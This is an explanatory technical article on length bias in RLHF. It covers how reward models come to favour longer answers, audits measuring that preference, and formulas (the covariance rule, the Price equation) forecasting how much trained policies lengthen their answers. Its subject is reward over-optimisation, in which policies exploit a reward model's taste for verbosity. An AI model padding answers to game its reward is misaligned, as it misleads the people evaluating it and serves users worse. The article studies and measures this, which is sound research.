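# Response length in RLHF: how far a reward model's preference for longer answers predicts longer answers

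## How a preference for long answers can enter training, and the two quantities to compare

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model so that it writes answers people like. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Language models often write longer answers after this training, and a likely cause is that reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores. Researchers measure the two effects separately, checking the reward model's preference for length before the language model's training and the change in the language model's answer length afterward.

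### From pairs of answers to a score

The work usually starts with a pretrained language model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. This model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The reward model has to turn many such picks into a rule that gives any single answer a number. The usual link between numbers and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that won, $y_l$ for the answer that lost and $r$ for the score. The model then gives the probability of the rater's choice as

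$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. If one answer leads by one point, the rater should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95% of the time.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. This loss is large when the model scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one, and close to zero when it does the reverse. Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding the same amount to every score would fit the data equally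 well, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and any measure of how much a reward model favours length has to compare a longer answer with a shorter one.

Length enters this procedure only through the pairs, and it can do so even if no rater cares about it. In the simplest case Liu and colleagues treat, the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and fitting it is a logistic regression on the feature differences between winner and loser. Suppose raters care only about how much correct information an answer contains, and the reward model detects correctness badly. Longer answers tend to contain more information, so length helps predict the winner and gets a positive weight.

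Instructions to raters can also favor longer answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. They gave raters five criteria in rough order of priority, with additional helpful information third and the amount of irrelevant information last, although irrelevant information could count for more in extreme cases. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) listed six qualities for summaries of Reddit posts, generally with the more important ones first, and put concision fifth. A rater who follows either list will penalize a padded answer less than an incomplete one.

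### From a score to a trained policy

The language model in training goes by the name of the policy, written $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

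Here $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the answers that the policy writes to each. The score $r(x,y)$ comes from the trained reward model. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference policy would rarely write. The weight β sets the penalty for each unit of KL (a nat, if the logarithm is natural).

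The KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation when the penalty was too weak. Light training produced summaries that people liked better. As the policy moved further from its starting point, people liked the summaries less, though the reward model still predicted a strong preference for them. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

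How far a policy moves from the reference policy also depends heavily on β. Three of their policies had 1.3 billion parameters, the same starting point and the same reward model. The policy trained with β at 0.10 ended 3.8 nats from the reference policy, the one with 0.07 ended 9.4 nats away, and the one with 0.05 ended 19 nats away, so halving β increased the distance fivefold. One reward model can therefore lead to quite different policies, and a developer can't tell from its scores alone which one training will produce.

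Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm for this step in the early systems. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete answer. PPO subtracts the KL penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word). A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect, and the update makes tokens more likely where the result beat the estimate and less likely where it fell short. PPO also clips each update so that, with the setting Nakano and colleagues used, the policy gains nothing further in one round from raising a token's probability by more than a fifth of its previous value.

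Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm, does not use a value function. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same prompt from the policy and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If the longer answers in a group score above the average, the update makes such answers more likely, whatever the reason for their scores.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It needs no further training of the policy, but it takes more computation for every prompt. In the WebGPT experiments, people preferred the best of 64 answers to an ordinary one 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a policy trained with PPO on the same reward model.

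Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, with the reference policy as the baseline. Its formula follows from the Bradley–Terry model and the objective above, so if the winning answers in the data tend to be longer, DPO can lengthen the policy's answers, and an auditor has no separate reward model to examine.

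### When a longer answer deserves its score

A higher score for the longer answer is not necessarily an error. Liu and colleagues' running example is a pair of answers from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements. The user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another answers in 33 words, naming Cyril Ramaphosa and adding that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, with good reason, since Zuma had left office in 2018.

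These two answers alone don't show how much of the preference is due to the extra words. We also need a third answer, such as "Cyril Ramaphosa is the President of South Africa", which has eight words. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a reward model gives −1 to the wrong answer, 1.5 to the eight-word answer and 2 to the 33-word answer. Of the three points between the wrong answer and the 33-word answer, 2.5 come from naming the right person and 0.5 from the 25 additional words. With that half-point difference, the reward model predicts that 62% of raters would choose the longer correct answer over the shorter one. The half point is justified if the warning is that useful to the user, and is an error if the warning is of no use.

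Length bias is the part of a reward model's preference for longer answers that better content does not explain. In the example, it is at most half a point, whereas simply comparing long answers with short ones would have given three points. This definition makes length bias awkward to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as better content.

Realised exploitation is how much training changes a feature of the policy's answers because the reward model overvalues that feature. For length, it is measured in tokens and may differ from the total growth. Suppose answers grow from 100 tokens to 150, and 30 of the new tokens carry information that readers wanted and that the policy would have learned to supply anyway. Then at most 20 tokens can count as exploitation. The cleanest estimate would come from comparing the run with a second one that is identical except that its reward model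 lacks the bias. Few developers will pay for a second run, so most published figures are for total growth.

The two quantities have different units because length bias is a gap in score between existing answers, while realised exploitation is a change in the answers a policy later writes. A large bias may have little effect if β is high or if the policy's answers already reach the maximum length the developers allow, and a small bias may have a large effect in a long training run with a low β.

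### Early observations, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and reported that the policies had learned to write longer summaries. They also tested the policies on news articles without further training. The larger model's summaries of these articles averaged 127 characters before reinforcement learning and 175 after it, an increase of 38%. The smaller model's went from 138 to 166, or 20%. Length accounted for some of the trained models' apparent success. After a statistical correction for length, people's preference for their summaries over human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, though people still chose the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time.

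The same researchers tested the reward models with edits. They asked people to improve existing summaries, then checked whether other people and the reward models preferred the improved versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model 62.6% of the time. (A table in the appendix gives 76.2% for people and 66.0% for the model.) When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred it 88.6% of the time and the model 89.2%. People also favoured the lengthening edits, perhaps because those edits were better. The reward model's extra preference for length shows in the shortening edits, where it chose the improved summary less often than people did.

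The smaller reward model chose 86.8% of the lengthening edits and 63.6% of the shortening ones, a gap of 23.2 percentage points. The appendix figures give the same gap for the larger reward model, but the policy trained against the larger one lengthened its news summaries by nearly twice as much in relative terms, with β at 0.05 in both cases. This hints that the gap may not reliably predict how much a policy's answers lengthen. The evidence is weak, however, because the two runs were not designed for this comparison, the edits concerned Reddit posts rather than news, and the policies differed in size.

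The measured preference for longer answers can also depend on which answers a researcher uses. When the pairs came from the smaller supervised model, the larger reward model chose the longer summary 54.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the human raters did. When the pairs came from the larger supervised model, it chose the longer summary 60.3% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the raters.

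Some of the same researchers soon worked on summarising whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) asked raters how good a summary was given its number of words, partly because a policy might otherwise write the longest summaries allowed. The limits were between 128 and 384 tokens.

There is less evidence that RLHF lengthens answers in web question answering than later citations suggest. *WebGPT* (Nakano and colleagues) did not report longer outputs after RLHF, although *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the works that had noticed them. The measurements on the *WebGPT* data come from later training runs.

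The problem reached the public with ChatGPT, whose launch post of 30 November 2022 listed among the model's limitations that it was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases (OpenAI, 2022). The post attributed this to bias in the training data, since "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and to over-optimisation, for which it cited the summarisation work of 2020 and a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton on how policies over-optimise reward models. The first cause explains how a preference for length enters the scores, and the second concerns how training then acts on that preference. The post quantified neither, and measuring how strongly a reward model prefers length would not by itself establish how much longer the answers would become.

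## Audits of reward models: how strongly they prefer longer answers

Researchers can audit a reward model without running reinforcement learning. They use the model to score a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution, and check how the scores vary with length. Reward models from 2023 usually scored longer answers higher, while several recent ones give padded answers lower scores.

### Slightly uneven data, strongly skewed scores

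In 2023 Singhal and colleagues first measured how often a rule that always picks the longer answer would find the preferred one in the training pairs. The rule was right 55.7% of the time on the WebGPT comparisons, which human raters had labelled. It was right 59.6% of the time on Stack, a set of technical questions where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. On RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model wrote both answers and was told to make one worse, it was right 63.1% of the time.

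Chance would give 50%, so the skew toward longer answers is mild, especially on WebGPT. The reward models trained on these pairs, all built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama, followed length much more closely. The researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and score among the eight, and averaged over prompts. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT, the least skewed dataset, produced the reward model that tracked length most closely, so the skew in the data does not by itself predict how strong a reward model's preference will be.

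A likely reason is that the WebGPT pairs contained little else to learn. The WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs, about six points more than the length rule. The reward models for Stack and RLCD picked it in 70% and 80% of pairs. To see which pairs the models had learned from, the researchers trained reward models for five passes over the data. After every pass except the first, they recorded how much higher the preferred answer in each pair scored than the rejected one. They called the average difference the model's confidence on that pair. For most pairs, this average was near zero, so the model had hardly learned to tell the two answers apart.

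Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by confidence and applied the length rule to each group. The rule's accuracy rose steadily with confidence. People had usually preferred the longer answer in pairs the reward model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs where it was confidently wrong and had scored the longer answer higher. They suggest that a small number of easy pairs, which length happens to explain, have a disproportionate effect on training. An uneven split between longer and shorter preferred answers can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation on RLCD was still 0.62 after retraining on length-balanced data.

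A reward model's preference for length also depends on what the raters are judging. When the same researchers trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because refusals are short and often harmless.

### Correlation, slope and covariance

A correlation of 0.72 shows how closely scores follow length, but not how many points a longer answer gains. Write $L$ for an answer's length in tokens and $r$ for its score, and let $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_r$ be their standard deviations among different answers to one prompt. The correlation $\rho$ and the slope $b$ are both rescaled versions of the covariance:

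$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,r)}{\sigma_L\,\sigma_r}, \qquad b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,r)}{\sigma_L^{2}}.$$

The correlation between reward and length has no units, so it doesn't measure how many points a reward model adds for a longer answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that had learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time in the WebGPT pairs would need to score the longer answer only about 0.23 points higher. If its scores rose linearly with length, the correlation would still be 1.

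The slope $b$ gives the gain in points per token. It does not account for how much the answers differ in length, and a steep slope has little effect when a policy's answers to a prompt are all about equally long. The covariance, $b\,\sigma_L^2$, includes both the slope and the spread of lengths, but it depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so it changes if another policy writes answers with a different spread of lengths.

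An invented example shows how the correlation and covariance between reward and length can change while the slope stays the same. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token on every prompt, and everything else about an answer varies its score with a standard deviation of one point, independently of length. On a factual question, where answer lengths have a standard deviation of 10 tokens, the correlation is 0.10 and the covariance is 1. On an open question, where the standard deviation is 100 tokens, the correlation is 0.71 and the covariance is 100.

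Doubling every score doubles the slope and the covariance but leaves the correlation unchanged. It also changes training, because multiplying the reward by a constant is equivalent to dividing β by that constant (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). Two reward models with the same correlation, or even the same ranking of every pair of answers, can therefore lead to different policies. None of the three measures shows whether the longer answers scored higher because they were longer or because they were better.

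### Newer reward models

The simplest way to update the 2023 results is to compare a reward model's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports this comparison on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. FsfairX, a 2024 model built on Llama 3, was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. GRM, with 2 billion parameters, scored 89.9% and 89.3%, and INF, with 70 billion, scored 96.7% and 95.7%.

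Those two models had almost no gap, so the pairs with a shorter winner were not simply harder. FsfairX's gap of 17 points therefore probably reflects a preference for length. Model size does not explain the difference, since the smallest of the three had the smallest gap. However, INF did much worse on RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers. Its accuracy was 92.8% when the better answer was the more stylish one, but 52.4% when the better answer was the less stylish one. Style in RM-Bench covers more than length, but the result shows that a reward model that looks unbiased on one test may still be biased on another.

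Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from correctness more directly, using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two or three times as long, averaging 477 words, with the same final answer. Each reward model had to choose between the incorrect solution and the original correct one, and between the incorrect solution and the longer correct one. If verbosity made no difference, a reward model would choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

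The researchers tested an older reward model, which OpenAssistant built on the DeBERTa network and released in 2023, and four newer ones from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives the results and three sets of correlations the researchers measured on other answers.

| Reward model | Chose correct over incorrect, ordinary version | Chose correct over incorrect, verbose version | Correlation across prompts, RewardBench 2 | Correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval | Correlation within prompts, GSM8K |
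|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. It chose the correct solution far more often when that solution was verbose, so it was responding to the extra text rather than to the mathematics. The newer models, by contrast, were all less accurate when the correct solution was verbose, and the Allen Institute's model lost 25 percentage points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that was curated to remove the preference for verbosity and overcorrected. Preferring a wrong answer to a padded correct one is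 an error, even if 477 words is too long for a school problem.

The experiment includes no verbose incorrect solutions, so it doesn't measure how often the reward model would score a padded wrong answer above a short correct one. A policy could exploit that mistake by writing more.

On RewardBench 2, a later version of the same benchmark, score correlated positively with length for all five reward models, including the four that had penalised verbosity in the mathematics test. These correlations can mislead because they pool answers to different prompts. A reward model may score all the answers to one prompt higher than all the answers to another, because its training never compares the two. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, length and score will correlate across the pool even when length has no effect on score within any prompt. A policy can't use such a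 correlation to raise its reward, because it doesn't choose its prompts.

Fein and colleagues compared across-prompt and within-prompt correlations between reward and length on a single set of answers, 64 for each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. The average absolute correlation for the five reward models was 0.316 across prompts and about two-thirds lower, 0.10, within them. Singhal and colleagues' figures of 0.55 to 0.72 were also within-prompt correlations, so the newer models' correlations are lower on the same measure, although the prompts and the policies that wrote the answers also differed.

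### The shape of the length–reward curve

A single correlation or slope describes the relation between length and score well only if that relation is close to a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve instead, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They then trained a small network, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict an answer's score from its length alone, which allowed the slope of the fitted curve to vary with length.

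Below 100 tokens, the fitted score rose almost in proportion to length. Above that, it flattened or, in some cases, fell slightly. An extra 50 tokens would therefore raise the score of a 40-token answer considerably but do little for a 200-token one. A slope measured on short answers would overstate what a policy gains once its answers are long, and one measured on long answers would miss the gain from lengthening short ones.

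The curve pools answers to different prompts, so part of its rise may come from differences between the prompts. The plotted answers end at around 300 tokens, so the curve doesn't show whether the rise continues for the much longer answers that many current models write.

The same paper reports that people preferred the longer answer in 58% of the pairs, a skew close to those of 2023. The ordinary Qwen reward model picked the preferred answer in 80.7% of the pairs where it was longer and 56.9% of those where it was shorter. For the ordinary Gemma reward model, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, so it did slightly worse than chance when people had preferred the shorter answer. Developers who train newer base models on uncorrected pairs can still expect a preference for length.

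### How much of the preference is earned

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that a judge's preference has two components, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. They argue that length affects preference mainly through information mass, because longer answers usually contain more information.

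One study used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Answers repeated three times, which added length but no information, won fewer than half of their comparisons, although a judge that simply counted words would have favoured them. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. When the researchers asked for detailed or concise answers without otherwise interfering with quality, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones beat the concise ones.

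This is good evidence that more words alone don't make GPT-4 prefer an answer. It is weaker evidence about reward models, which score each answer separately and may have learned cruder rules. DeBERTa's jump from 49.5% to 83.7% looks more like the result of such a rule, although the rewritten solutions did contain more explanation. Conditional entropy also measures how much information an answer contains, not how useful it is, so an invented statistic can raise it as much as a true one.

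Another approach is to change the length of an answer and leave everything else alone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing existing answers can mislead. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also have more typos, a reward model whose scores depend only on typos will seem to respond to sentiment. Having a language model rewrite each answer to change only one feature doesn't fully solve this, because the language model tends to fix the typos too. *RATE* therefore rewrites each answer twice. To measure the effect of length, the language model would shorten a long answer and then lengthen the result, and the researchers would compare the reward model's scores for the two rewrites. Both rewrites have had their typos fixed, so the effect of fixing them cancels out.

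The cancellation works if the rewriter's unwanted changes are the same in both directions. Length is a hard case because lengthening tends to add content and shortening tends to remove it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the method on questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and found that reward models and chatbots acting as judges preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time. In one of their sample pairs, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise in 10 words, while the verbose one, at 41 words, also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A preference for the verbose answer may partly be a preference for those details. They also collected three human judgements on each of a sample of pairs, and the reward models often disagreed with the majority about verbosity, which suggests that added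 details don't fully explain the models' preference.

If longer answers scored higher only because they were better, subtracting the effect of length from the scores should make a reward model less accurate. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used answers of similar length to estimate the part of each score that length could predict, then subtracted it. Accuracy on RewardBench rose for nearly all the reward models they tested, and the worst loss was about one point. Shinoda and colleagues applied the same correction to their models. FsfairX, which had the large gap, improved from 86.7% to 90.1%, while GRM, which had almost none, fell from 89.0% to 88.7%. Some of the preference for length in models like FsfairX was therefore error, but how much is uncertain, because the correction also removes credit for whatever goes with length, including useful detail. Zhao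 and colleagues doubt that human preferences are entirely independent of length, since people often want thorough answers and sometimes ask for them.

### What an audit cannot show

The Allen Institute's model gives longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, slightly lower scores among AlpacaEval answers to the same prompt, and much lower scores when a mathematics solution is tripled in length. None of these results alone is the model's true length bias. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a reward model's reliance on a set of features as the weights in the linear formula that best predicts its scores on the audit distribution. Those weights depend on the reward model, the chosen features and the audit distribution, so the same calculation on other answers generally gives different weights.

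As the policy changes during training, the distribution of its answers (the policy-induced distribution) may include kinds of answer that the audit never contained. For example, two reward models could give identical scores to every answer in an audit set where no answer exceeds 300 tokens, even if one stops rewarding length at that point and the other continues. Once a policy's answers reach 300 tokens, only the second model rewards it for making them longer.

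Corrections make the problem worse. If a developer estimates the weight on length from the audit distribution and subtracts it, the corrected model will have a weight of exactly zero on those same answers, by construction. Passing the audit then proves little. Huang and colleagues' method illustrates this, although it uses a curve rather than one weight. In Fein and colleagues' AlpacaEval test it cut the average correlation across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within prompts was 0.116, no better than the 0.10 before correction. (Fein and colleagues proposed a correction of their own, which later work retested.)

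Lamparth and colleagues also prove a more general limit. A correction meant to remove a bias may succeed, shift the pressure onto another feature that correlates with length, or go too far and make the trained policy worse. All three outcomes can produce identical results on every possible audit score, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each answer in the set. A larger benchmark of fixed answers doesn't solve this. They recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two reference policies, using best-of-n or actual training, and measuring how length and other features change in the resulting answers.

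## Theory: what determines how far a rewarded feature moves

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate some of training's effects on a policy without a training run. The solution depends on the reward model, β and how much the reference policy's answers already vary. The same length bias can therefore lengthen answers by 16 tokens or by 144.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

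Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average of $r(y) - \beta \log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$ over its own answers. Now build another policy by multiplying the reference probability of every answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

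Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)] + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. KL is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting an exponential tilt.

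If β is 0.05 and one answer scores 0.1 points above another, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's grows by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the answers' probabilities, as Lamparth and colleagues note, because the resulting factor also multiplies $Z$ and cancels.

### The covariance rule

Let $f(y)$ be any feature of an answer that someone can measure, such as its length. Its average under the optimal policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f e^{r/\beta}] / \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. If $r/\beta$ differs little from one answer to the next, we can replace $e^{r/\beta}$ with $1 + r/\beta$ (after removing the constant part of the reward) and get

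$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(f, r)}{\beta}.$$

The covariance rule uses the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts if there are many. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the rule in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* and use it to forecast training runs.

In an invented example, the lengths of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. The reward rises by 0.002 points per token, and β is 0.05. The covariance between length and reward is 0.002 × 60², or 7.2. Dividing this by β gives a shift of 144 tokens, so the optimal policy's answers average 344 tokens.

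The rule is exact here, although $r/\beta$ varies a lot. Multiplying a normal curve over length $L$ by $e^{0.04L}$ gives another normal curve with the same standard deviation and a higher mean. Completing the square in the exponent gives a new mean of 344.

The KL divergence between two such curves is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, which is 144²/7,200, or 2.88 nats. Half of the new policy's answers are longer than 344 tokens, compared with fewer than 1% of the reference policy's. The extra length adds 0.288 points to the average reward, and the KL penalty subtracts half of that.

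If the reward is normally distributed, the KL divergence equals the reward's variance divided by $2\beta^2$, so halving β should quadruple it. In the summarisation runs of Stiennon and colleagues, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL divergence fivefold, which is fairly close to the prediction given that the formula does not account for how the policies were trained.

### One bias, several outcomes

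The table changes one thing at a time in the example. The reward per token is 0.002 in every row except the last, where it is zero.

| Change to the example | Mean length at the optimum | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 344 | 2.88 |
| Standard deviation of 20 tokens instead of 60 | 216 | 0.32 |
| β of 0.025 instead of 0.05 | 488 | 11.52 |
| Length penalty of 0.001 per token | 272 | 0.72 |
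| Generation limit of 300 tokens, with no reward for unfinished answers | about 265 | about 1.2 |
| Reward of 0.12 per standard deviation of thoroughness, which has a correlation of 0.5 with length | 272 | 2.88 |

The spread of lengths matters most, because growth is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. Cutting the standard deviation from 60 tokens to 20 cuts the growth to a ninth, from 144 tokens to 16. For the same reason, using the average standard deviation across prompts underestimates the average growth. If half the prompts have a standard deviation of 60 and half have 20, the average growth is 80 tokens, but using the average of 40 gives 64.

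The length penalty lowers the slope of reward against length. If the reward rises by 0.002 per token, subtracting λ = 0.001 per token halves the slope to 0.001, which also halves the growth in length. A λ of 0.002 would cancel the growth, and a larger one would make answers shorter than they were before training. Since reward models differ in slope, the same λ can be too weak for one and too strong for another.

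The lengths of finished answers still follow a normal curve centered at 344 tokens, but the generation limit cuts it off at 300, which leaves a mean of about 265. Halving β then raises the mean by only 19 tokens, to 284, compared with 144 tokens without the limit.

This result assumes that a finished answer's reward is exactly 0.002 times its length, so every finished answer beats an unfinished one. Subtracting one point from every finished answer's reward leaves the comparisons between finished answers unchanged, but a 300-token answer now scores −0.4, while an unfinished one still scores zero. The optimal policy would then run past the limit almost every time, although the reference policy did so for only 5% of its answers. Preference data do not determine the zero point of a reward model's scores, so a developer who gives unfinished answers a score of zero should check whether finished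 answers score above or below that.

In the last row, the reward model has no length bias. It rewards thoroughness, and thorough answers tend to be longer, so the covariance between length and reward is 0.5 × 0.12 × 60, or 3.6. Answers grow by 72 tokens, the same as with a real length bias and a penalty that removes half of it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call changes in a trait that the reward does not target "trait hitchhiking". If readers value the thoroughness, none of these 72 tokens is realised exploitation, so growth alone is poor evidence that a reward model prefers length.

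### Before the policy reaches the optimum

A training run may stop long before the policy reaches $\pi^*$, and some runs have no KL penalty and therefore no such optimum. A version of the rule for a single update covers these cases. It comes from an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

Write $\omega(y) = \pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)$ for the factor by which an update changes the probability of an answer. Over the old policy's answers, $\omega$ averages 1. The change in the average of a feature is therefore

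$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{t}[f] = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega f] - \mathbb{E}_t[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}_t[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega, f).$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation, and it holds for any update that only changes the probabilities of answers the old policy could write. The full equation also has a transmission term, which covers changes in the trait values of individual members of the population. Soubki and colleagues explain that this term can matter for a trait inside the network, such as a pattern of activations, because the pattern for a given answer may change when the weights do. The term is zero for length, because a given answer has the same number of tokens whichever version of the model writes it.

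The equation is not yet a forecast, because nobody knows $\omega$ before the update. To get one, assume that the update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta A}$ and rescales, where $A$ is the answer's reward minus the average for that prompt and η is a small step size. Then $\omega \approx 1 + \eta A$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{t}[f] \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_t(f, r).$$

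After $T$ steps, the feature has moved by about $\eta T$ times the covariance, provided the covariance stays roughly constant. This has the same form as the covariance rule, with $\eta T$ in place of $1/\beta$. The step size $\eta$ grows with the optimiser's learning rate but is not equal to it, so researchers have to estimate it from an actual run.

Wang and colleagues join the two versions by adding the pull of the KL penalty, which strengthens as the policy moves away:

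$$\mathbb{E}_{T}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f] \approx \frac{1 - e^{-\eta\beta T}}{\beta}\, \mathrm{Cov}(f, r).$$

When $T$ is much smaller than $1/(\eta\beta)$, the fraction is close to $\eta T$ and β hardly matters. When $T$ is much larger, it is close to $1/\beta$ and the learning rate hardly matters. In the running example, with an invented η of 0.1, answers have grown by the following numbers of tokens:

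| Steps | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 91 | 113 |
| 600 | 137 | 224 |
| No end | 144 | 288 |

After 600 steps, responses are 87 tokens longer with the lower of these two values of β, but a developer who compared them for only 10 steps would conclude that the KL penalty has no effect on length. Many real runs probably fall between these two cases. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the policy settled after moving about half as far as $1/\beta$ implies.

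The rule changes for GRPO, which divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. The first step then changes length by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(L, r/\sigma_r) = \eta\rho\,\sigma_L$, where ρ is the correlation between length and reward within the prompt. This change no longer depends on the slope, so doubling all the scores has no effect on the step, and the correlations that audits report are more useful for GRPO than for algorithms without this division. If the reward model scores all the answers to a prompt equally apart from a tiny preference for length, the correlation is 1, and GRPO pushes toward longer answers as hard as if the preference were large.

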